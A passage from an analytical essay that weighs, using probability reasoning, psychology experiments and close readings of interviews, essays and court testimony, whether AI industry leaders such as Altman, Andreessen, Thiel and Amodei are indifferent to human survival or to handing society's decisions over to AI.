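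Now suppose that a critic searches 100 statements for a chilling one and publishes it. The reader learns only that at least one of the 100 was chilling. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, if the leader is indifferent, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if he cares. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.15, and the probability of indifference rises only from 10% to about 11%. Even if the quotation is identical to the one the reader picked at random, it is now very weak evidence, because the critic would probably have found something like it whether or not the leader cared.

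More quotations don't necessarily strengthen the case for indifference. A leader who cares would make about 20 chilling remarks in 1,000 statements, so a critic could write an essay quoting the five worst remarks of almost anyone who talks enough. Finding no chilling remarks in 100 statements would be strong evidence that the leader cares, because the probability of indifference would fall to about 0.5%, but critics seldom publish such findings.

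These calculations assume that each statement is independent of the others, but people repeat themselves. If the 100 statements were ten speeches given ten times each, a critic would find a chilling one about 40% of the time if the leader was indifferent and 18% if he cared. The likelihood ratio would be about 2.2 and the probability of indifference about 20%, so the search would have weakened the evidence much less. For the same reason, a critic shouldn't count a line that the leader repeated in ten interviews as ten pieces of evidence.

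The result also depends heavily on how often someone who cares would make the remark. Suppose indifferent leaders make an extreme remark in 1% of their statements, and leaders who care make it in only 0.01%. Finding such a remark at random would raise the probability of indifference to 92%, and finding one by searching 100 statements would still raise it to about 88%. So a critic accused of cherry-picking has a good answer if hardly anyone who cared would ever say such a thing. Famous moments, such as Thiel's hesitation when an interviewer asked him whether the human race should endure, raise the same question of how often someone who cared would do the same.

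### Counting statements instead of choosing them

Readers would get much better evidence from a critic who read all 100 statements, or a random sample of a larger number, and reported how many were chilling. The results below use the same invented rates and the same starting probability of 10%.

| Chilling remarks in 100 statements | Likelihood ratio | Probability of indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.5% |
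| 2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 36% |
| 8 | 87 | 91% |

If a tech leader made 100 remarks about human survival and only two were chilling, the full set would be evidence in the leader's favor, though a critic could write a damaging article from those two. To count fairly, the critic would need to decide in advance what counts as chilling, and preferably have people classify the remarks without knowing who made them. Nobody seems to have done this for tech leaders.

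The closest available evidence is a study of how people argue about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI's risks and effects in 364 appearances on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. It covered almost every episode rather than selecting striking ones. Two language models independently broke each guest's case into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision, which produced 1,943 conclusions. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

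For existential risk, the researchers then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find the points where they began to disagree. In roughly 7,500 pairs of contradictory arguments, about 40% of these points were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were value judgements. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

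This is some evidence against the idea that optimists are relaxed about AI because they value humanity less, but it is weak evidence about indifference. A podcast guest can call extinction unacceptable without having to act on it, and an indifferent guest would say the same. Guests also left about 42% of the value judgements unstated, and the models supplied whatever premise would make the argument coherent, so they may have credited a speaker with a concern he doesn't have. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. Their method could still help a critic who wanted to count a leader's remarks, since it would process the dull statements along with the quotable ones.

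### How readers misjudge speakers

Readers can misjudge people even from a fair sample of their statements. Three well-known experiments help explain how. Many psychological findings disappear when other researchers repeat the work. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that only 151 of 274 published claims held up. The three experiments have held up better, although one has been tested much less than the others.

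Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, started from the sensible principle that we learn most about a speaker from a statement he makes freely and few others would make. They gave 51 students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly an exam answer by another student. They told some students that the writer had chosen a side and others that the instructor had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

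| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

A reader should learn almost nothing about a writer's own view from an assigned essay, so the gap in the bottom row should have been close to zero. The students allowed for the assignment, but only enough to halve the gap. In a second experiment, with college debaters, readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They still thought him more favourable to Castro than speakers assigned the other side. Part of this inference may have been reasonable, since Jones and Harris suggest that a fluent case for Castro might show that the writer had practice in making one. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a teaching page about the experiment, says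 that researchers have replicated the effect for more than 30 years.

A chief executive's position partly dictates what he writes in public. His lawyers read it, his investors expect confidence, and his job requires him to sound as if he has a plan. Even readers who know this will probably take too much of what he writes as his own view, whether he is boasting about replacing human labour or writing tenderly about humanity. However, he chose his job and can leave it, so he has less of an excuse for what he writes than a student who can't easily refuse an exam question.

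Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivated one of the two parties in political conflict. People rated their own party higher for love of its own side (4.47) than for hatred of the other (3.63), but rated the opposing party higher for hatred (4.56) than for love (3.53). Surveys of Israelis and Palestinians found the same pattern, although Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love.

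In a further study of 331 partisans, the researchers offered some participants money for judging the other party accurately. Those without the offer rated the other party 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love, while those with it gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70. So people could take a kinder view of their opponents when they had a reason to try, though some may just have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not a proven mistake. If each side says it acts from love and its opponents act from hatred, they can't both be entirely right, but the ratings don't show which is wrong.

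This effect has had the least testing of the three. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, wrote that nobody had replicated it. They found a large effect in two samples of more than 600 American partisans each, but hadn't registered their plans in advance. They also replaced a question about indifference in the original measure of hatred with one about disdain because, they say, it didn't fit well with the questions about dislike and hatred. That makes sense, since someone who hates you is not indifferent to you, but it means that their study didn't test how readily people see *indifference* in their opponents. Nobody appears to have tried the experiment on AI companies and their critics. If the effect applies to them, it should also affect executives who think that their critics hate progress.

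The last experiment comes even closer to the accusation, because the businessman in it says he is indifferent. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. His vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little. Among those who read about the harm, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the benefit said that he had not helped it intentionally.

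This result is very robust. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings with volunteers from 36 countries and territories, and only about half held up, including Knobe's. The difference between the two versions was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original, according to *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) tested the result on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In that study, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 92.5% said the benefit was not.

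Philosophers disagree about whether these answers are a mistake. Perhaps "intentionally" partly expresses blame, and a chairman who knowingly harms the environment deserves a lot of it. But his motive was profit in both versions. A reader who decides that an AI company would be killing people intentionally can easily go on to say that its leaders *want* people dead, as the title of Solnit's essay does. Knobe's respondents never said that the chairman wanted the harm. The chairman in the story also says plainly that he doesn't care, and critics of real leaders usually have no such statement to cite.

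### Powerful people who mean what they write

Readers who accept all this may become too forgiving, because almost any remark can be explained away as a joke, a thought experiment, the result of a bad day or a line meant for investors. Anyone who defends a leader this way should be able to name a statement from him that would change their mind. If no statement would, they are ignoring his words as completely as someone who dismisses all statements that are easy to make.

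In July 2021, seven months before he invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Some readers took it for nationalist rhetoric. The essay is a good example partly because he acted on it, and a fair test would include all the alarming essays by people who then did nothing. But when someone has the power to do what he describes, wrongly dismissing his words can do readers far more harm than wrongly believing them. That is a reason to take precautions even when the probability that he will act is low, without exaggerating that probability.

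Hostile motives are sometimes real. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had football fans and supporters of political parties play games for money in which they could help their own group or harm a rival one. Hatred of the rival group could be an important motive, depending on how hostile the groups were, what kind of harm the game allowed and whether their quarrel was a moral one. So a person who attributes his opponents' conduct to hostility may be showing the tendency that Waytz and colleagues found and still be right.

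A speaker is more likely to mean what he says when he repeats it over several years, gives reasons for it, and stands by it when asked whether he is serious. Someone who cared about human survival might carelessly say something chilling, but he would probably take it back when an interviewer read it to him. Sutton has defended succession at length to more than one interviewer and answered their objections, so it would be condescending to insist that he can't believe in it.

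### What a bad motive proves

Even if a critic showed that a leader was indifferent to human survival, that wouldn't make the leader's arguments wrong. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is called the *genetic fallacy*. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, warned the public that his competitors' alternating current was deadly. His motive was obvious, but high-voltage lines did kill people. Similarly, if Amodei proposed safety audits only to burden his rivals, the audits might still prevent a disaster. The same applies to critics. Torres's reading of a movement isn't false just because Torres left it and now quarrels with it.

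Motive matters much more when readers can't check a claim. Anyone can examine an argument for building AI quickly, but when a company says its private tests found nothing alarming, outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. They have good reason to consider what the company stands to gain.

The law can make some statements more credible by penalizing lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a range of situations between cheap talk, where people can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where they can keep quiet but can't lie. A company's prospectus for a share sale is closer to disclosure than a podcast is, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have a strong reason to be accurate about their revenue in a prospectus, but much less reason to be accurate about their leaders' feelings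 for humanity, because a false claim about feelings would be very hard to disprove in court.

Motive also matters for decisions that outsiders don't see. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 decisions a year that affect safety, and outsiders learn about 50 of them. An indifferent leader and one who cares might handle those 50 identically, because both know that people are watching. The other 950 would depend much more on what the leader wanted and whether staff felt able to object. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask what sort of person is making those decisions, even though the leader's interviews are a poor way to find out. The question would be much less urgent if inspectors could see all 1,000.

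## Four public statements read in context

Critics of tech leaders often quote the same few texts, and usually the same sentence or two from each. Four of the best known are an essay by Altman, a manifesto by Andreessen, an interview in which Thiel hesitated, and several remarks by Amodei that caused a public quarrel in November 2026. Because people picked these texts out for being alarming, they are a poor sample of what tech leaders say, but it is still worth finding out what each man committed himself to. Six questions help:

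1. What are the exact words?
2. What was the speaker arguing, or what question was he answering?
3. Does he endorse the outcome, predict it, or only suppose it?
4. What comes next in the same text?
5. What has he said about it at other times, and what did he stand to gain by saying so?
6. Does it support the claim that he (a) wants AI to replace humanity, (b) is indifferent, (c) cares but accepts a grave risk, (d) thinks replacement inevitable and regrets it, or (e) cares and is mistaken about what is safe?

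The third question causes most of the confusion, because people easily mistake suppositions for wishes. Someone could say "If AIs ran the hospitals, fewer patients would die" whether they hope for that future or dread it.

### Altman on designing our descendants

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman wrote, "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He guessed that humans could either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and dwindle to a side branch of evolution, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, so in the first future digital intelligence replaces humans.

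Altman was arguing that people and machines had already begun to merge. He said phones told people what to do, and algorithms that no single person still understood determined what they felt and thought. He wasn't altogether pleased about this, and complained in a footnote that he was angry and unhappy more often than he used to be and could "still wistfully remember" having an attention span. He thought the process "probably cannot be stopped" and that superhuman AI would arrive unless we destroyed ourselves first. He expected humans and AIs to fight if they were two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, so he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and hoped for "one team" whose members all cared about one another's well-being.

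In the essay, he predicts that superhuman AI is coming, guesses at two ways it could go, and says which he prefers. The bootloader line, which critics quote most, describes the future he hoped to avoid. He ends by asking the whole world to take the matter more seriously and coordinate.

Torres thinks the future Altman prefers would also mean human extinction. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres reasons that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so humans could join it only by becoming digital. Torres argues that digital humans would be a new species and that ours would no longer exist.

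This argument works only if everyone on the team belongs to one species, which Altman doesn't say. He says that the team's members should care about each other. He also uses "merge" loosely, and his examples include electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Torres objects that friendship with a chatbot isn't a true merge, and most people would agree. But it is a merge in Altman's sense, and it could leave every human body on Earth unchanged.

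Torres also applies Altman's warning about a future without a merge to a future with one. The Truthdig article says Altman believes that people who refuse to merge will be enslaved and die out. But Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "any version without a merge will have conflict", in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a world where no merge happens and said nothing about people who refuse to join one, though Torres may be right that they would fare badly. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) goes further and says that, by Altman's own account, we will be enslaved and then eliminated, and that this is his "best-case scenario". In Altman's essay, the best case is the merge, which is the way to escape that fate.

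Torres has better evidence in the same 2016 interview, where Altman described a "full-on-crazy version of the merge" in which people upload their brains into the cloud, and said "I'd love that." He was plainly expressing a wish to live as software himself, and readers who think an upload would replace a person rather than preserve them can count this as evidence for claim (a). Torres can also fairly object to the word "we". Altman writes about what "we" will design and become, but most people would refuse to have their brains uploaded, and he doesn't discuss what should happen to them.

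Altman sounds different now. In May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". In November, Castro reports, he told the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, quotes him as saying that month: "I want people to have the agency over the future." Torres suspects that he wrote the May post to calm people worried about layoffs. That may well be true, and because he gives up nothing by making such statements, they are little evidence of whether he has changed his mind.

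His worry about control predates the layoffs, though. In 2017 he complained about algorithms that nobody understood, and in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". He has mainly changed the remedy he recommends in public, from joining the machines to staying in charge of them. He hasn't entirely given up the first remedy, since he wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly".

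*The Merge* is weak evidence for indifference, because an indifferent man would not need to look for a best case for humanity. Claim (d) doesn't quite fit, since Altman thought superhuman AI was inevitable but didn't think humanity was bound to fade away. Claim (c) is the closest match, because he thought a technology he was helping to build might displace humanity and kept building it while hoping for a better outcome.

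### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He also lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, risk management, and "trust and safety", the industry's name for work against fraud and abuse on its platforms.

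Critics can read this as contempt for human survival, since he lists worry about it among his enemies. His choice of "patron saints" could also support that reading. They include Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, listed under his online alias, and the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

Andreessen endorses speed, and the reason he gives is that delay kills people. He expects AI to find cures and to prevent car crashes and pandemics. He also says that markets and technology serve humanity, and that the planet could hold 50 billion people or more. Someone who wanted humanity replaced would be unlikely to hope for about six times today's population.

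That reason depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose again that AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would result in 20 million deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by a quarter of one percentage point, it would save an average of 20 million of the world's eight billion people, enough to offset those deaths. Andreessen's word "any" is therefore correct only if the danger is tiny or delay does almost nothing to reduce it.

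Andreessen does think the risk is tiny. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, and said that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Someone who believes that will see existential risk as a false alarm that leads to deaths, and will oppose it much as a doctor opposes a vaccine scare. None of the five claims fits him if he is right. If he is wrong, the manifesto is a good example of (e), an error about the danger by someone who cares.

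His belief about killer AI doesn't explain the rest of the list. Airlines and hospitals keep people alive by managing risk, so someone mainly concerned with preventable death would not object to risk management. People exaggerate in manifestos, and he addressed this one to founders his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would like to fund. The firm also gains if governments don't regulate AI. None of this means he is indifferent to whether people live, but he seems to have made very little effort to find out whether he might be wrong, and such carelessness can also kill people.

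### Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel about people in AI who hope to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine. The Nation (2025) reprints what followed. Douthat asked whether such talk was fantasy, hype or delusion, or whether it worried Thiel, and Thiel said "Um, yeah." Douthat then said he supposed Thiel "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel said "Uh", then "Well, I don't know", and started a sentence twice without finishing it. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel said "so many questions" were implicit in this. Douthat asked again, more simply, whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, and added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

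Thiel immediately explained what he meant. Torres quotes him saying that changing one's clothes or sex organs doesn't go far enough, and that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and entire bodies. Torres concludes that transhumanists like Thiel apparently want to create a new species to rule the world. In Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*, another critic concedes that Thiel said nothing "overtly monstrous" and found him thoughtful and articulate, but was disturbed that such a powerful man would discuss the largest questions of human existence with such detachment.

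On the charitable reading, Thiel hesitated because the question was unclear. Douthat had just been talking about successor species and mergers. If people became immortal, with new bodies and altered minds, some would say the human race had endured and others that it had ended. Thiel hoped for a change like that, so he had to decide what the question meant before he could answer.

On this reading, the meaning of "the human race" matters as much as Torres says it does. But the reading fits badly with Torres's charge that transhumanists stretch the definition of humanity to reassure outsiders, because someone practised at that would have said yes immediately. Thiel also said nothing about ruling the world. He spoke of people being "able to" change themselves, which suggests a choice, and he said of uploading, "I'd rather have my body". Torres accepts that Thiel doesn't seem to favour replacing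 people with separate AIs.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the pause might change a reader's opinion of Thiel. Suppose the reader starts with a 60% probability that he has ordinary feelings about human survival, 30% that he is a transhumanist who wants people to survive in a radically altered form, and 10% that he is indifferent. If a person with ordinary feelings would hesitate 2% of the time, a transhumanist 50%, and an indifferent person 20%, since most indifferent people would just say yes, then after the pause the probability that his feelings are ordinary falls to about 7%. The probability that he is a transhumanist rises to about 82%, and the probability that he is indifferent rises to about 11%.

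So Thiel's hesitation is quite good evidence that his hopes for humanity are unusual, which anyone who knew of his interest in living much longer would have guessed. But it is hardly any evidence that he doesn't care. To raise the last figure much, a critic would have to argue that indifferent people hesitate more often than transhumanists do. Douthat's prompting made the eventual "yes" easy to say, so it isn't much evidence in Thiel's favour either.

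A less famous part of the interview is better evidence of how Thiel might act. He argued that a tyrant could come to power by frightening people with existential risks, including AI, and promising to halt dangerous science. Someone who fears such a tyrant more than he fears AI will resist strict controls, however much he wants humanity to survive. That resistance would fall under claim (c) if he thinks the danger from AI is grave and accepts it, or claim (e) if he has underestimated the danger.

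### Amodei and the quarrel over handover

Mills's Axios article of 25 November 2026 described a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. The article included four remarks by Amodei, taken from a *New York Times* interview, a CBS interview, Lex Fridman's podcast and his essay "Machines of Loving Grace".

| Where and when | Words quoted | Subject | Kind of statement |
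|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, February 2026 | "we really want to turn it over" | "life-critical, safety-critical cases" | Endorsement |
| CBS, February 2026 | "needed for the defense of democracy" | Weapons that fire without human involvement | Supposition |
| Fridman's podcast, November 2024 | "they'll be ordering humans" | Scientific research | Prediction |
| "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans" | An economy that no longer needs human labour | One possibility among several |

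Three of the four statements look milder in context. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Fridman asks what a typical day will be like for a biologist working with very powerful AI. Amodei says the AIs will at first resemble graduate students working for a human professor. Then "at some point it'll flip around", and the AIs will be the principal investigators, the scientists who run a lab and direct others. "So I think that's how it'll work on the research side," he concludes.

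Mills put the remark under the heading "Education". By the next day, even that context was gone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) carried an agency story in which Amodei had simply predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", as if they would lead everyone. About fifteen minutes before the remark, he had told Fridman that AI needed "popular and democratic legitimacy", and that it would be wrong for "a small group of people who are developing these systems" to decide what was best for everyone. He expressed no regret about AIs running laboratories, so it is fair to infer that he doesn't mind the idea, but not that he wants them to run countries.

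Elsewhere in the conversation, he guessed when powerful AI would arrive and predicted that people would clip his answer and "crop out" the caveats.

Amodei made the CBS remark while defending Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and after President Trump had ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). According to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the interview took place hours after the defence secretary had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. In a transcript on the site Cockatoo, Amodei says of fully autonomous weapons that "perhaps they may at some point be needed" to defend democracy, because adversaries may one day have them, but that today's AI is nowhere near reliable enough. Mills kept the condition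 about adversaries, so she didn't misquote him, but few of her readers would have guessed that he was explaining why he wouldn't supply the technology.

The line about rewarding humans is from a passage on what might replace wages once AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests a large universal basic income, an economy of AI systems that pass resources on to people, or "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency he borrows from science fiction. He also says people may turn out to be economically valuable after all. He warns that all these ideas have "tons of possible problems" and that society must prevent dystopian versions. In the preceding section, on government, he writes that he is "not suggesting that we literally replace judges with AI systems". Mills did call the AI-run economy one possible future, and noted that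 the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. Still, most people would find such an economy frightening, and Amodei mentions it quite calmly.

The *New York Times* remark doesn't need the same kind of defense, because it is an endorsement and he appears to mean it. People who share his view point to self-driving cars. They say that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. This is an argument for giving up some control so that fewer people die. It would be odd to cite it as evidence that he doesn't care whether people live.

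Mills's account of Anthropic's staff relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. They described a consensus "among some employees" that people will eventually find a safe way to put superintelligent systems in charge, and that in many cases they should. That could be half the company or a dozen people. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose "silent consensus" lecture had made a similar claim about the whole industry, told her that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles and that some people there think it is good. He works for a competitor, but he said so under his own name. If the sources are right, some people at Anthropic support a safe handover that leaves humans alive to benefit from it, which is different from wanting humanity replaced.

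Amodei answered the same day. He denied wanting humans to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used that month. He contrasted this with letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting AI do such tasks is "clearly desirable" in many cases and will save a lot of lives, though he also thought some deployments might have to slow down or stop to protect jobs.

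Axios stood by its story, and a spokesperson told *Newsweek* that the report "speaks for itself". Both sides can be right, because they were talking about different things. The article's main claim concerned some decision-making power. The phrase "free will" came from the headline and from critics who see a slippery slope. Amodei denied the stronger claim about free will but, as the *Straits Times* pointed out, did not address his earlier remarks. Mills had also reported that Amodei expects people to want to keep control in many cases, even at the price of poorer decisions, which is close to his denial.

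His distinction between governing and completing tasks works well for cars but badly for many of the decisions people care about most. An AI that chooses which patient gets a donated kidney is completing a life-critical task but also deciding who lives. The economy of AI systems in his essay would be worse, because whoever decides what each person receives is governing them. People could also lose control without voting to hand it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics.

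The same difficulty arises at Anthropic. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that builds better AI, and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude "to build successive frontier models fully autonomously". He didn't say where the limit should be. The filing for Anthropic's share sale, where false statements can bring legal penalties, says that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. That falls short of full autonomy, but it leaves humans with much less of the work than the phrase "human supervision" might suggest.

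Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects to the appeal to democracy itself. In Lovely's view, the companies are trying to make people obsolete, and "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance". Amodei can't easily reply that nobody voted for the steam engine either, because he has said that AI is far more consequential than an ordinary invention and needs democratic legitimacy. The objection is strong, but it is about consent, and Amodei could be wrong about consent and still want humanity to survive.

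### Who gained from the quarrel

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", after Anthropic announced a breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem. Earlier that month, Altman said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all "agency and control and voice in the future". Neither man named Anthropic, but both compete with it, and it had listed its shares only the week before Mills's article appeared. A rival benefits if the public comes to think of Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge. Mills also found that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it was feeding the public backlash against their industry.

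Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Whether a company does anything different in its products is a good test to apply to Wang and Altman, since passing it takes more than words. Amodei's own post was also only words. On the day he wrote it, Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price, and a chief executive in that position would deny wanting to surrender human free will whatever he thought.

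The quarrel was about who should make decisions, so it has little bearing on whether any of these men cares about human survival. Amodei's four remarks, together with his estimate elsewhere of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, fit (c), or (e) if he is wrong to think that Anthropic reduces the danger. The remarks don't support (a) or (b).

### When a forecast is a plan

Most of the dispute over the four texts is about whether a forecast or a conditional statement counts as a wish. Altman's "bootloader" remark describes one of two possible outcomes. Andreessen's charge of murder assumes that the AI would have been safe. Thiel paused over a future that Douthat had described to him. Amodei predicted who would run laboratories and allowed that democracies might one day need a weapon he was refusing to sell. The wishes stated plainly in these texts are for other things, such as speed, an immortal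 body, an uploaded brain, or machines that make fewer fatal mistakes. Someone might reasonably fear where those wishes lead, but none of them is a wish for human extinction.

How strongly a prediction suggests what the speaker wants depends on how much control he has over the outcome. Defenders of these men tend to argue only that predicting something is different from wanting it. They can point to a meteorologist, who may predict a flood and still care about the people downstream. Critics can answer that a restaurant owner who predicts that his restaurant will close on Mondays is telling you his plans.

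The head of an AI company is somewhere between the two. When Altman wrote that superhuman AI was going to happen, he was talking about the whole world, and OpenAI could not have prevented it alone. His prediction is therefore weak evidence of what he wanted, although it was also a convenient belief for someone already building the technology. A leader's forecast about his own products is closer to the restaurant owner's. If Amodei thinks AIs will run laboratories and give orders to the humans in them, and his company is building AIs that could do so, he is at least willing to help it happen.

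Someone can be willing to help something happen without wanting it, and an interviewer could learn more by asking the speaker whether he would prevent what he forecasts if he could. Fridman could have asked Amodei this in 2024, but instead asked whether the AIs would be the ones to invent the next CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Amodei said they would.

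## Private remarks, diaries and court evidence

Altman, Andreessen, Thiel and Amodei all knew that strangers would read or hear what they said. Lawsuits have since exposed things that people in the industry wrote to one colleague or only to themselves. People have little reason to lie in their own diaries, so private writing can be better evidence of motives than public statements, which are easy to make insincerely.

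Few private records are that private, though. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with others in 2015 and later fell out. In a 2023 email quoted in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Altman told Musk that his attacks on the company hurt. Musk apologised, but answered that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He launched a rival company, xAI, the same year. Musk was about to compete with an old friend, so even in this email he might have wanted to persuade Altman that his reasons were noble.

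Lawyers also quote selectively, much as a critic searches interviews for a chilling remark. The exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ran to hundreds of pages, and each side showed the jury the lines that looked worst for the other. But unlike a magazine article, a trial lets the other side show the jury the rest of the page and lets lawyers ask the writer under oath what he meant.

### Musk's story about Larry Page

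In the most famous private remark in this debate, Google's co-founder Larry Page is supposed to have called Musk a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Torres and other critics cite the story as evidence that a very powerful man wanted machines to succeed humanity.

The earliest published version of the argument between Page and Musk is in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark was one of the guests who heard them argue late into the night at a party in 2015. In his account, Page said digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Page's main worry was that paranoia about AI would delay this utopia or lead the military to take AI over. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page at times accused him of being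 specieist.

Two more versions appeared in 2023. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, a three-day event in Napa Valley in July 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it at a birthday party two years earlier. In Isaacson's account, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk warned that AI might replace humans entirely without safeguards. Musk told the story again under oath in court on 28 April 2026.

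| Version | Date of the quarrel | Page's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, an eyewitness (2017) | 2015 | Digital life is the next step, and freeing it will almost certainly end well |
| Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) | 2013 | Why would it matter if machines surpassed humans? |
| Metz and colleagues (2023) | July 2015 | People merge with machines, many intelligences compete, and the best wins |
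| Musk's testimony (2026) | 2015 | AI will bring utopia, and Musk is a "specieist" |

Whether the quarrel happened in 2013 or 2015 affects what it can explain. Fortune (2023), retelling Isaacson, reports that Musk went to Demis Hassabis shortly after the 2013 party and urged him not to sell DeepMind to Google, saying that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so a quarrel in 2015 couldn't have prompted that appeal. It could have prompted Musk to help start OpenAI in December 2015, which is the account he gave the jury. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". The two men may have argued more than once.

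Musk had good reason to tell it that way, because he was asking the jury to believe that he had paid for a charity to protect humanity, and he competes with both Google and OpenAI. His memory of his own role is also not always reliable. In 2023 he wrote that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. Under oath he put the figure at $38 million and said "I was mistaken", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. His account of a conversation at a party can't be checked against bank records the way a donation can.

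Tegmark's version deserves the most weight because he was there and published it before xAI existed and seven years before the lawsuit. He wasn't neutral, since Musk had given his institute $10 million for AI safety research, but his account is the most favorable to Page.

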